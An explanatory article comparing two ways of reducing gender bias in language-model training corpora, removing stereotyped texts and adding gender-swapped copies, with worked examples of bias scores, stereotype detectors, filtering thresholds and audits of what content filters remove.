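# Removing biased texts or adding gender-swapped copies: two ways to reduce gender bias in training corpora

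## Gender bias in training text and the two ways of editing it out

A training corpus is the collection of texts from which a language model learns, such as a news archive or a copy of Wikipedia. These texts associate some occupations, traits and activities more with one gender than the other, and models reproduce those associations. Developers can try to correct this in the finished model, or they can edit the text before training. Two editing methods have become common. Exclusion removes the texts that look most stereotyped, while counterfactual augmentation keeps the original texts and adds copies with the genders swapped.

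### How a model learns the link

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. For example, in an invented corpus of 200 sentences, 100 begin "She is a" and 100 begin "He is a", and "nurse" completes six of the "she" sentences and one of the "he" sentences. A model that fits this corpus perfectly gives "nurse" a probability of 6% after "She is a" and 1% after "He is a". The model learns to associate nurses with women without anyone writing a rule, because the association helps it predict the text.

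Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, describe a real model in which "doctor" was about 5% more likely after "He is a" than after "She is a", and "nurse" was about 2% more likely after "She is a". These gaps are small, but the researchers also found that bias grew during training as the loss fell. This would be expected from the arithmetic above, because gender is a usable cue and a model that predicts the corpus better makes more use of it.

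The model represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, called a word embedding. Training derives these vectors from the contexts where words occur, so words with similar meanings end up close together. The differences between vectors also carry meaning. In the standard example, used in *Improving Gender-Related Fairness in Sentence Encoders* (Dolci, Azzalini and Tanelli, 2023), the step from "king" to "queen" runs in roughly the same direction as the step from "man" to "woman". The same arithmetic has also produced the analogy that man is to programmer as woman is to homemaker, and training on professionally written news does not prevent this.

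A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole sentence. Dolci and colleagues used InferSent, a Facebook AI program that produces such vectors, to measure how far sentences point along a "gender direction", the line that best separates pairs such as she and he or woman and man. "My mother is a nurse" scored 0.30 and "Someone is a nurse" scored 0.18, although no word in the second sentence states a gender. The researchers attributed this to "nurse". That is plausible, but each of their three examples contains "mother", "nurse" or both, so there is no baseline for the 0.18.

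Newer models still show the pattern. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on identifying people's occupations from short biographies. When only the first name changed, the model tended to misclassify pastors with strongly feminine names and dietitians with masculine ones. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that the pronouns 22 models chose for 40 occupations also followed occupational stereotypes.

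The skew does not always favor men. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 models, whose training data are public, labeled people described only by occupation and education as female more often than US labor statistics would warrant, except in heavily male-dominated jobs. Every stage of post-training, the further training that follows the main corpus, raised the odds of a female label. Yet one post-training corpus had only a 7.7% surplus of female words, which is too small to explain the effect, according to the study. Counts of gender words in a corpus can therefore be a poor predictor of how a model will behave.

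Corpus builders care because such models help to read CVs and rank search results, and they will soon have a legal reason in the European Union too. *Article 10* of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against any they find. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products.

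### Two kinds of bias in a corpus

Representation bias means that a corpus mentions one gender more often than the other, as when it has 160 sentences about men and 40 about women. Association bias means that a neutral word appears more often with one gender than with the other. The invented corpus above has only association bias, since "she" and "he" are equally frequent but "nurse" follows "she" six times as often as it follows "he".

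Raw counts can blur the distinction. If one sentence in twenty mentions a nurse, for men and women alike, the corpus of 160 sentences about men and 40 about women contains eight male nurses and two female ones. "Nurse" then looks like a male word only because the corpus has more sentences about men. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the pronoun in the opening fragment and measuring what follows it, so the greater frequency of "he" doesn't affect the comparison.

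OntoNotes 5.0, a corpus widely used for training language software, has two gender imbalances. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) found in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* that over 80% of the entities it refers to with a gendered pronoun are male, and that male mentions are more than twice as likely as female ones to contain a job title. Adding more mentions of women would correct the first imbalance but could leave the second in place if those mentions contained no job titles.

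Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, also distinguish explicit stereotypes, which appear in individual sentences, from imbalances that only a count over the whole dataset reveals. "Women are bad drivers" is a stereotype by itself. "She is a nurse" is an ordinary statement (in the US figures that Zhao and colleagues use, 90% of nurses are women), and it contributes to association bias only because "He is a nurse" appears so rarely. Removing individual texts therefore suits the sentence about drivers, but is less suited to the sentence about the nurse because no single text is the problem.

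### What each method does to "She is a nurse"

Exclusion gives each text a bias score, which measures how strongly the text is gender-stereotyped, and removes texts that score above a threshold. If "She is a nurse" scores above the threshold, it is removed from the corpus and not replaced. Some papers call this data subtraction or filtering.

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of the text with gender words swapped for their counterparts. Gender words are words whose meaning includes a gender, such as "she", "mother" and "actress", and some studies also include given names. A corpus that contains "She is a nurse" will then also contain "He is a nurse".

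Counterfactual substitution swaps gendered words in the same way but keeps only one version of each text. "He is a nurse" replaces the original with a set probability, usually one half. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) proposed this variant in *It's All in the Name*. They make the random choice once per document so that a person's gender stays the same throughout.

The table shows all three applied to the invented corpus of 200 sentences, assuming that the threshold catches every sentence with "nurse", whichever pronoun comes before it, and that augmentation copies every sentence.

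| Treatment | Sentences in all | "nurse" after "She is a" | "nurse" after "He is a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 6 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Exclusion | 193 | 0 of 94 | 0 of 99 |
| Augmentation | 400 | 7 of 200 | 7 of 200 |
| Substitution (on average) | 200 | 3.5 of 100 | 3.5 of 100 |

All three methods close the gap between 6% and 1%. With augmentation and substitution, "nurse" ends up at 3.5% after either pronoun. With exclusion it falls to zero, and the model learns no link between nurses and women because the word no longer appears in its training text. Thresholds used in practice are less drastic. Dolci and colleagues removed between 3% and 10% of their corpus, and at such rates a common word can survive, along with some of its association with one gender.

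### Where the methods came from

Gender-swapped training text dates from 2018, when Zhao and colleagues used it for coreference resolution, a narrower problem than language modeling. Coreference resolution is the task of finding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing, for example whether "he" in "The doctor ran because he is late" refers to the doctor. The researchers tested three systems, and all of them linked pronouns to occupations more accurately when the pairing matched gender stereotypes. They then made a copy of the training corpus with male and female entities swapped, and trained on both versions together. To their knowledge, nobody had used gender swapping this way before.

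On the harder of the two kinds of test sentence, the neural system's accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases fell from 27.2 points to 2.1 on a 100-point scale. Its score on ordinary text fell only from 67.2 to 66.5. The improvement did not come from the swapped corpus alone, because the researchers also replaced names with placeholders and used word embeddings with the gender component removed.

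Lu and colleagues independently had the same idea a few months later. They extended it to language models and named it counterfactual data augmentation.

Removal grew out of efforts to trace a bias to particular documents. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018; published 2019), Brunet and colleagues estimate how the bias of an embedding would change if a given document were absent. Their method identifies the documents whose removal would reduce the bias most, without retraining the embedding for each one. Bansal (2022), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing*, describes this method as complementary to augmentation. Dolci and colleagues have since tried both remedies on one corpus of more than 570,000 sentence pairs, and Görge and colleagues run them one after the other in a single procedure.

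### The case for each

Excluding biased texts leaves the rest of the corpus as people wrote it, with its grammar and facts unchanged. Swapping genders can introduce errors. Lu and colleagues had to stop their program from turning the queen in "Queen Elizabeth" into a king, and Görge and colleagues still count grammatical and factual errors among the method's unsolved problems.

The other argument for removing biased text is that swapping keeps harmful wording. Adding a gender-swapped copy of "Women are bad drivers" keeps the insult and adds one about men, which balances the corpus without improving it. Görge and colleagues therefore remove strongly worded stereotypes and swap only sentences in which they detect no stereotype. Dolci and colleagues describe as an intuition their expectation that a model will not internalize stereotypes missing from its training text. This intuition is weaker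 for associations spread over thousands of harmless sentences.

Augmentation is appealing because it discards nothing, and each context it copies occurs once with a woman and once with a man. Lu and colleagues describe the result as matched pairs that differ in gender but share the same correct answer, so gender no longer helps with prediction. Zhao and colleagues stress that the other regularities in the text survive. A model can still learn from the copied sentences what nurses do and where they work.

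Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that augmentation, which keeps both the original texts and their gender-swapped copies, makes a corpus statistically unlike natural language, since almost every word then occurs an even number of times. They proposed substitution for this reason. It is less clear how much harm the duplication does. They say its effect on an embedding is hard to predict, and when they compared the two methods under the same swapping rules, substitution left somewhat less bias on some tests and somewhat more on others. Substitution also has the drawback of replacing the original gender words in about half the documents.

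The choice between the methods therefore depends on how they affect the corpus's size, its diversity, and the residual bias, meaning the gender bias that a model still shows after training on the edited text. The effect on size is the easiest to predict, since exclusion shrinks the corpus, augmentation can double it, and substitution leaves it the same size. Diversity, the range of words, subjects and situations in the text, is harder to judge from a sentence count. The highest-scoring sentences that Dolci and colleagues found were about football, baseball, beauty pageants and make-up, so a low enough threshold could remove much of what a corpus contains on those subjects. A swapped copy adds a sentence but hardly any new content.

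Measuring residual bias requires testing the model itself. Görge and colleagues further trained existing models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on text they had filtered and balanced, and the models did not consistently score better on bias tests. The researchers attribute this partly to the tests.

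## Scoring texts for gender bias

Exclusion requires a bias score for every text before removing any. Augmentation can copy a whole corpus without scoring it, but a score makes it possible to copy only the texts that lean most towards one gender. Dolci and colleagues used the same score for both purposes. It adds up how far the neutral words in a sentence lean female or male, according to the word vectors of a trained model. Görge and colleagues instead use language models to identify whether a sentence expresses a stereotype, and then rate the strength of its wording.

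### The gender direction

Azzalini, Dolci and Tanelli introduced the vector-based score in *Bias Score* (2022), using GloVe, a popular set of word vectors with 300 numbers per word. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction for gender, but doing the same with "man" and "woman" gives a slightly different one, because no two words differ only in gender. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues therefore combined several such differences into a single gender direction in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016).

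Dolci and colleagues followed them, using ten pairs that include pronouns (she–he), family words (mother–father) and one pair of names (Mary–John). They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the direction that accounts for the most variation in a set of vectors. The first component explained 58% of the variance, far more than any other, and they took it as the gender direction, *g*. They then repeated the analysis with 50 pairs. The new first component explained less (41%), but its cosine with the original direction was above 0.93, so the result depends little on the choice of pairs.

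The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Words such as "mother" have a positive cosine with *g*, and words such as "father" have a negative one. The cosine should be near 0 for a neutral word, but it is 0.286 for "dress".

### From words to a sentence

Dolci and colleagues set the value of every gender word to zero, because a sentence about a woman isn't biased merely because it contains "she". Their list of gender words has 6,562 entries, of which 5,765 are given names from US Social Security records.

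Each remaining word gets a weight for its importance in the sentence. The sentence encoder InferSent produces 4,096 numbers for every word, computed from that word and the words around it. It then builds the sentence vector by max-pooling, which keeps the largest number that any word has at each of the 4,096 positions. A word's importance, *I*(*w*), is the share of positions in which that word supplied the largest number. In "A man is playing the saxophone", "saxophone" supplies 1,106 of the 4,096 numbers, so its importance is 27%.

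The bias score multiplies each neutral word's cosine by its importance and adds up the products:

female score = Σ cos(*w*, *g*) × *I*(*w*), over neutral words with a positive cosine

male score = Σ cos(*w*, *g*) × *I*(*w*), over neutral words with a negative cosine

absolute score = Σ |cos(*w*, *g*)| × *I*(*w*), over all neutral words

The researchers work through "She likes the new pink dress":

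| Word | Importance | Cosine with *g* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 12.13% | set to 0 | 0 |
| likes | 17.48% | −0.057 | −0.0100 |
| the | 8.35% | −0.102 | −0.0085 |
| new | 14.70% | −0.001 | −0.0001 |
| pink | 12.84% | 0.257 | 0.0330 |
| dress | 14.87% | 0.286 | 0.0425 |

The female score of 0.0755 comes entirely from "pink" and "dress". The male score is −0.0186, so the absolute score is 0.0941. (The importances add up to only 80%, presumably because the full stop also has some importance.) That is high for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), the corpus of short English sentence pairs that Dolci and colleagues edited. Each pair's score is the higher of its two sentences' absolute scores, and only 5% of pairs scored above 0.0756.

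The male score looks less sensible, because nearly half of it comes from "the", which is not a masculine word. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) offers a likely explanation. Scores based on GloVe tend to come out male for frequent words and, on average, female for rare ones. To test whether this pattern reflected real bias, the researchers shuffled the text of Wikipedia, which kept each word's frequency but destroyed its context. The metrics still detected bias, although the shuffling had removed any that was real. Part of the bias score therefore comes from how common the words are.

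### What the highest scores pick out

In SNLI, the highest female scores went to sentences such as "Beauty pageant wearing black clothing" (0.135), "A showgirl is applying makeup" (0.123) and "The bikini is pink" (0.121). "Football players scoring touchdowns" had the most extreme male score (−0.150), and "Baseball players" scored −0.138. Dolci and colleagues conclude from such examples that high scores are associated with stereotyped or sexist sentences.

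The examples are better evidence that the score detects topics than that it detects bias. "Football players scoring touchdowns" makes no claim about men, and "The bikini is pink" doesn't mention a person. Detecting topics can still be useful, because plain match reports can together teach a model to associate football with men. But a sentence teaches that association most directly when it also contains a gender word, and the score doesn't account for this. The researchers found no gender words to swap in about 40% of the highest-scoring pairs.

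They also scored two other corpora, with stranger results. In STS-Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs used to test similarity of meaning, the sentence scored as most male was "Capello resigns as England manager" (−0.122). The top ten also included "Obama takes offensive against Romney in debate" and "Russians rally against Putin's rule". The ten sentences scored as most female included "A kitten is drinking milk". The list of gender words contains given names but no surnames as such, so the vectors for Capello, Obama and Putin probably reflect the men's own gender. If so, the score counts a person's actual gender as bias, which the list was supposed to prevent.

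In the first 10,000 entries of MultiNLI, a corpus similar to SNLI but with more varied sources, the fragment "And knitting and" scored 0.074. "Lipstick lesbians wear heavier makeup than straight women", which generalizes about a group of people, scored only 0.066. A threshold between the two scores would remove the fragment and keep the generalization.

The score also depends on the length of the text. Because the importances are shares of a fixed total, the score works like a weighted average. A short text made up only of gendered topic words gets the most extreme score, but in a long sentence, neutral words dilute the effect of a stereotype. This is a modest problem in SNLI, where most sentences are short, but it would be a serious one for scoring whole web pages.

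A low score doesn't prove that a text is harmless. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) repeats an earlier criticism that closeness to a gender direction is only one form that bias can take. Methods that reduce this closeness leave most pairs of words about as similar as before. "Nurse" could have a cosine near zero with the gender direction and still be close to other words that people associate with women.

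### Why "he is a nurse" and "she is a nurse" score alike

GloVe vectors are static, meaning a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. "Nurse" therefore has the same cosine in "He is a nurse" as in "She is a nurse", and both pronouns count as zero. The two sentences' scores can differ only through the importance weights, which InferSent computes from the whole sentence, so the scores should be about the same.

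An exclusion threshold low enough to remove "She is a nurse" will normally remove "He is a nurse" too, although the second sentence weakens the stereotype. The score also cannot be used to measure whether augmentation has worked, because a gender-swapped copy scores about as high as its original.

A contextual encoder separates the two cases because it computes each word's vector from the sentence around it. Dolci and colleagues adapted their score to SBERT, a contextual sentence encoder. To find its gender direction, they swapped the gender words in more than 100 sentences and analyzed the differences between the original and swapped versions. The first component explained 78% of the variance.

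With SBERT, "She is a homemaker" had a female score of 0.167, and "He is a homemaker" had a male score of −0.026 and no female score. "This is a homemaker" had a female score of 0.081. A threshold of 0.1 would remove only the stereotypical sentence, which is closer to what someone removing biased texts wants.

However, the gender of the subject now affects the cosine of every other word. In "She likes the new pink dress", the cosines of the neutral words ranged from 0.350 for "pink" to 0.399 for "the", and the female score for the sentence rose to 0.197. Most of that seems to come from "she" and very little from the dress. Dolci and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to separate correct gender information from bias. Filtering by this score could remove sentences just because they are about women, which would worsen representation bias in a corpus that already mentions men more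 often.

Sentences with a neutral subject avoid the problem. "Everyone likes wearing pink dresses and playing football" had a female score of 0.169 and no male score, even though it pairs a female stereotype with a male one. Reversing the order of the two activities lowered the female score only to 0.143. The researchers found no explanation in earlier work but suspect that female stereotypes are more common in the training text.

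### Detecting a stereotype, then rating it

Görge and colleagues define a stereotype as a set of beliefs about the probable traits and behavior of a social group. Under their method, a sentence can therefore contain a stereotype only if it mentions a group, or a member of one, and attributes something to it. "The bikini is pink" does not qualify because it mentions neither. The method first filters sentences with a word list, which for gender keeps only those that contain a word from 142 male–female pairs. This saves computing time, but it misses insults that are not on the list and stereotypes spread over two sentences, such as "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers".

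In the first step, the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct reads the sentence and answers a fixed series of questions. It identifies the group and what is said about it, then decides whether this is a belief about the group or a factual statement, and whether it concerns behavior or traits. It judges whether the sentence contains a stereotype only after answering these questions. The researchers wanted this step to miss as few stereotypes as possible, even if that meant more false alarms.

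The second step rates the sentences picked out in the first. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, records features of their wording, called linguistic indicators. These include whether a sentence refers to a whole group ("women") or an individual ("Lotta"), whether it describes a lasting trait or a single event, and whether it uses abstract words ("she is aggressive") or concrete ones ("she kicks him"). According to the sociolinguistic theory behind the method, general and abstract wording makes a stereotype stronger. The model doesn't rate the stereotype itself, which limits the influence of its own biases.

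A formula then turns the indicators into a strength score:

strength = β₀ + β₁*A*₁ + β₂*A*₂ + … + βₙ*A*ₙ

Each *A* is 1 if the sentence has a certain feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each β is the weight of that feature. In *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid (2025) fitted the weights to human rankings by linear regression. To produce the rankings, people repeatedly compared four stereotyped sentences and chose the strongest and the weakest. The generality of the group label had the most influence on the score.

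The score differed from the human one by 0.07 on average for sentences not used to fit the regression. The human scores ranged only from about 0.35 to 0.7, so the typical error was a fifth of the range. The score also did not reflect what a stereotype alleged. "Blacks don't get into nature very much" and "Black people will steal anything" both received 0.629 because their wording had the same features. The later version by Görge and colleagues adds an indicator for whether the described behavior is negative, neutral or positive, and stretches the scale so that scores run from 0 to 1.

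The first step should classify "She is a nurse" as a factual statement about one person and let it through, so the method can do little about association bias.

### How accurate the detection is

Görge and colleagues compared their method with three existing detectors. ALBERT-V2 is a small model trained to recognize stereotypes, Llama-Guard-3-8B is a general safety filter, and Perspective API rates how likely a comment is to attack someone's identity. The two test sets were 237 simple sentences from StereoSet, a benchmark of purpose-written stereotypes, and 134 sentences from Small Heap, a corpus of 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, news and Wikipedia.

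The table gives accuracy first and macro-F1 second. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that were flagged correctly with the share of true cases found. Macro-F1 averages F1 over stereotypes and non-stereotypes, so the larger class doesn't dominate.

| Detector | StereoSet | Small Heap |
|---|---|---|
| Görge and colleagues, first step only | 93.4% / 91.9% | 68.7% / 65.6% |
| Görge and colleagues, both steps | 93.1% / 91.4% | 79.9% / 72.0% |
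| ALBERT-V2 | 93.4% / 91.4% | 58.2% / 55.7% |
| Perspective API | 83.7% / 77.3% | 67.2% / 63.6% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 76.5% / 60.7% | 68.7% / 53.8% |

Every detector did worse on real text. ALBERT-V2's performance dropped the most, probably because its training data included StereoSet. The strength score made no difference on the simple sentences but raised accuracy on Small Heap by 11 points.

Human annotators found stereotypes in only 31 of the 134 Small Heap sentences, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been 77% accurate, close to the two-step method's 79.9%. Such a detector's macro-F1 would have been only about 43%, however, so the two-step method is clearly useful. The published figures imply that the first step alone found about 27 of the 31 stereotypes and raised about 38 false alarms. Adding the second step cut the false alarms to about 15, but it also cut the stereotypes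 found to 18 or 19.

Even this result may be optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold, 0.69, on the same sentences they used for the comparison. In a second test, on 150 sentences about age that the first step had flagged, the best threshold was 0.63 and macro-F1 was 60.1%. The Small Heap test set also isn't typical of the corpus. Stereotypes are rare in ordinary text, so the researchers included many sentences on which several detectors had agreed or disagreed.

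The mistakes tend to involve sentences that mention minorities or discuss discrimination. "He's a muslim somali immigrant" scored 0.72, although it states facts about one man. A sentence in which a woman criticized a group as "racist, sexist, homophobic" scored 0.99. Görge and colleagues consider the false alarms acceptable, since removing some extra sentences does not interfere with reducing bias. That is reasonable when few sentences are removed. Of about 556,000 Small Heap sentences that mentioned a gender, age group or religion, the first step flagged 6.6%, and 2.8% remained above the threshold after the second. But if most false alarms are sentences about minorities or discrimination, the filter removes text that a fair corpus needs.

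The method also takes much more compute than the bias score of Dolci and colleagues, which needs only one pass through a small encoder. This method runs a model with 7 billion parameters on every sentence that mentions a group and one with 70 billion on those it flags. Smaller models were noticeably worse at recognizing the linguistic indicators when Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid tested them.

### Measuring a whole corpus

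Neither score captures representation bias. Görge and colleagues measure it with the Demographic Representation score, or DR, which they adapted from HELM, a set of tests for language models. They count the words that refer to each group and compare each group's share with an equal share:

DR = ½ Σ |*n*ᵢ / *N* − 1/*M*|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of words for group *i*, *N* is the total for all groups, and *M* is the number of groups. A corpus with 160 male words and 40 female ones has shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Each share differs from one half by 0.3, so DR = ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. A balanced corpus scores 0, and a corpus that mentions only one of two genders scores 0.5.

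Small Heap contains 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones. The male share is 71.6%, which gives a DR of 0.216. A version in which other researchers had replaced many gendered words with neutral ones had a DR of 0.145. DR hardly depends on the length of the word list, because a few very common words account for most of the count. Once the list included the 30 most frequent words for each gender, adding another changed DR by less than 0.00001.

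DR has no sign, so readers need the counts to tell which group has the higher count. Scores for different numbers of groups aren't directly comparable, because the maximum depends on the number of groups, *M*. Görge and colleagues give this maximum as 1/*M*, but that is right only for two groups. In general it is 1 − 1/*M*, or 0.8 for five groups, which is why their score for five religions could reach 0.409. Comparing the counts with equal shares is a choice, and the researchers note that one could use each group's share of the population instead.

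DR does not measure association bias. The invented corpus of 200 sentences has a DR of 0 even though "nurse" appears much more often with one gender than the other. Finding that imbalance requires counting how often the word appears with each gender.

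## Removing texts above a threshold

Exclusion has five steps: choosing the unit of text, scoring every unit, setting a threshold, removing the units that score above it, and inspecting the removed text. The choice of unit determines how much harmless text is removed along with each stereotype.

The sentence is the smallest unit commonly removed. Görge and colleagues split documents into sentences, remove those above the threshold and join the rest in their original order. This wastes little text but can leave gaps. If the sentence that introduces a nurse is removed, "She" in the next sentence no longer refers to anyone. Removing whole documents avoids such gaps, but a single sentence can then lead to the removal of an entire article.

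Dolci and colleagues removed sentence pairs because each SNLI entry consists of two sentences and a label that records whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One entry pairs "Two men are outside and talking to each other" with "The men are discussing football". If the sentence about football scores above the threshold, the harmless first sentence is removed too. Many sentences also occur in several pairs, so a single high-scoring sentence can lead to the removal of more than one entry.

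After the removal, Dolci and colleagues shuffled the remaining pairs and divided them again into training, development and test sets. The new test set therefore contains no high-scoring pairs, so results on it cannot show whether a model has become worse at the missing subjects. The researchers checked accuracy on outside tasks, which is safer. Another solution is to set aside an unfiltered test set before removing anything.

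Checking the filter requires at least two random samples: one of removed texts, to find false alarms, and one of texts just below the threshold, to find biased texts the filter missed. Comparing removal rates across subjects and groups of people can also reveal losses too small to notice in a sample.

### Percentile and absolute thresholds

A percentile threshold removes a fixed share of texts, while an absolute threshold removes every text that scores above a set value. Dolci and colleagues used percentiles to make four versions of SNLI, removing the highest-scoring 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of pairs (about 17,000 to 57,000).

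The highest score in SNLI is 0.1498 and the 95th percentile is 0.0756, so removing the top 5% of pairs halves the highest score. The distribution has a long, thin tail, in which the top 5% of pairs cover about as wide a range of scores as the other 95%.

Removing everything above a threshold always brings the highest score down to that threshold, so halving that score is less impressive than it sounds. The average changes much less. The removed pairs make up a twentieth of the corpus and none scores above 0.1498, so the average falls by less than 0.05 × 0.1498, or about 0.0075.

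A percentile threshold lets the developer know the size of the final corpus in advance, but it removes the same share of any corpus, however biased. A 95th-percentile threshold would remove 5% of a corpus with no stereotypes at all, and applying it to SNLI a second time would remove another 5%. An absolute threshold of 0.0756 would remove nothing the second time.

An absolute threshold can also hold two corpora to the same standard, but only if the same model scores both. "She likes the new pink dress" had a female score of 0.076 with InferSent and 0.197 with SBERT, so a threshold of 0.1 would keep the sentence under InferSent and remove it under SBERT.

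### Setting the threshold from human judgments

Görge and colleagues set an absolute threshold by finding the strength score that gave the highest macro-F1 on human-labeled sentences. The best thresholds on their two samples were 0.69 and 0.63, and they used 0.626 to filter the whole corpus. This removed 15,645 sentences, or 2.8% of those that mentioned a gender, age group or religion. Because the method works on the structure of single sentences, the researchers did not apply it to sentences longer than 47 tokens, which stayed in the corpus.

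When the researchers ran the procedure separately for each attribute, it removed 2.6% of the sentences that mentioned gender, 3.4% of those that mentioned age and 7.8% of those that mentioned religion. Web text may stereotype religions more often, but the detector also makes mistakes about religious minorities, and the removal rates alone are not enough to tell which explains the higher figure for religion.

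Macro-F1 is a reasonable default, but it doesn't reflect how much each kind of error matters to the developer. It also depends on how common stereotypes are in the labeled sample. They made up 23% of the enriched sample from Small Heap, far more than in ordinary text.

### Why an accurate detector can remove mostly harmless text

Suppose that 1% of a million sentences are stereotyped. A detector finds 90% of the stereotyped sentences (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). It removes 9,000 of the 10,000 stereotyped sentences and 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones. The detector classifies about 95% of all sentences correctly, but only about 15% of the sentences it removes are stereotyped.

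Raising the threshold reduces both kinds of removal, but not equally. The table continues the example with invented error rates for four thresholds.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Stereotyped sentences removed | Harmless sentences removed | Stereotyped share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 15% | 9,700 | 148,500 | 6% |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
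| High | 70% | 1% | 7,000 | 9,900 | 41% |
| Very high | 40% | 0.1% | 4,000 | 990 | 80% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium removes 2,000 more stereotyped sentences, but it also removes 39,600 more harmless ones, about 20 for each stereotyped sentence. Lowering it from medium to low removes about 141 harmless sentences for each additional stereotyped one. The developer has to decide how many harmless sentences are worth losing to remove one stereotyped sentence.

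The best threshold also depends on how common stereotyped sentences are. In this example, the very high threshold has the highest F1 when 1% of sentences are stereotyped, but the medium threshold would have the highest if 23% were, as in the enriched Small Heap sample. A threshold tuned on an enriched sample is therefore likely to be too low for the corpus itself.

Most of the sentences removed by the filter that Görge and colleagues built could be false alarms. The filter removed only 2.8% of the sentences it considered, so its false-positive rate on ordinary text cannot be much above 3%. But if only 1% of the sentences it considered were stereotyped, at least 1.8% were removed by mistake, which is nearly two-thirds of all removals.

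### What content disappears

False alarms cluster in certain subjects, which makes them more harmful than if they were spread evenly across the corpus. In SNLI, the highest-scoring sentences are about women's fashion and beauty or men's sport. "A defensive player almost intercepted the football from the quarterback" is among the five sentences that scored as most male. A model trained without such sentences has less chance to learn what a quarterback does.

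Removing some of these texts does very little to reduce gender bias. About 40% of high-scoring SNLI pairs have no gender word to swap, which would be roughly 23,000 of the 57,000 pairs in the top 10%. Few of them link a subject directly to men or women, so filtering them out mainly removes sentences about topics like football and bikinis.

Filtering may also remove texts that quote or criticize stereotypes, and with them part of the corpus's discussion of sexism. Görge and colleagues count a quoted stereotype as a stereotype, because repeating one can help to spread it. Their filter gave a score of 0.72 to a sentence describing the stereotype of the Italian mother cooking pasta as a common view in its time and place, and they list this as a correct detection. One of the examples used to teach the detector its task, a sentence about women in science having to fight harder than their male colleagues,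 is also labeled as a stereotype.

The third kind of loss is writing by and about minorities, and the best evidence for it comes from filters for offensive language. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus of web pages that Google researchers built to train language models. Its filter removed any document that contained a word from a blocklist, which was originally made to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions.

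The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by subject. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a sample of removed documents that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

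Dodge and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate each document's dialect. The filter removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The model had learned the dialects from tweets, so its labels for longer web pages are uncertain, but labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold difference. *Data Caricatures* (2025), which evaluated 16 filters, also reports that African American Language is better represented in C4 before filtering. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build web corpora.

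Newer audits have looked at gender. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They identified the people named in the text, looked up their gender and origin in the Wikidata database, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. The table gives their results for people from Western countries.

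| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Profanity-check, a classifier used for the Pile corpus | 0.21% | 0.89% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText, pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% |

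The first five filters look for harmful language, and all of them removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The last two keep documents that resemble a collection considered high-quality, and they removed mentions of men more often. Part of the gap in the first group reflects the purpose of the filters, since the occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. Other removals are harder to defend, such as those triggered by the phrase "married to", one of the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list.

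The study covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, and the filters for harmful language removed less than 5% of mentions in every group. Still, running one of these filters before correcting gender bias may slightly increase men's share of mentions in the corpus.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to judge 500 Common Crawl sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that four filters had flagged. One reason they often gave was that a sentence contained practical information. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a description of how to examine a wart. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the 88.5% is not an estimate for web filtering in general.

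The same study reports that, among sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters, the C4 blocklist flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. These rates therefore do not measure how often the blocklist removes ordinary sentences about women.

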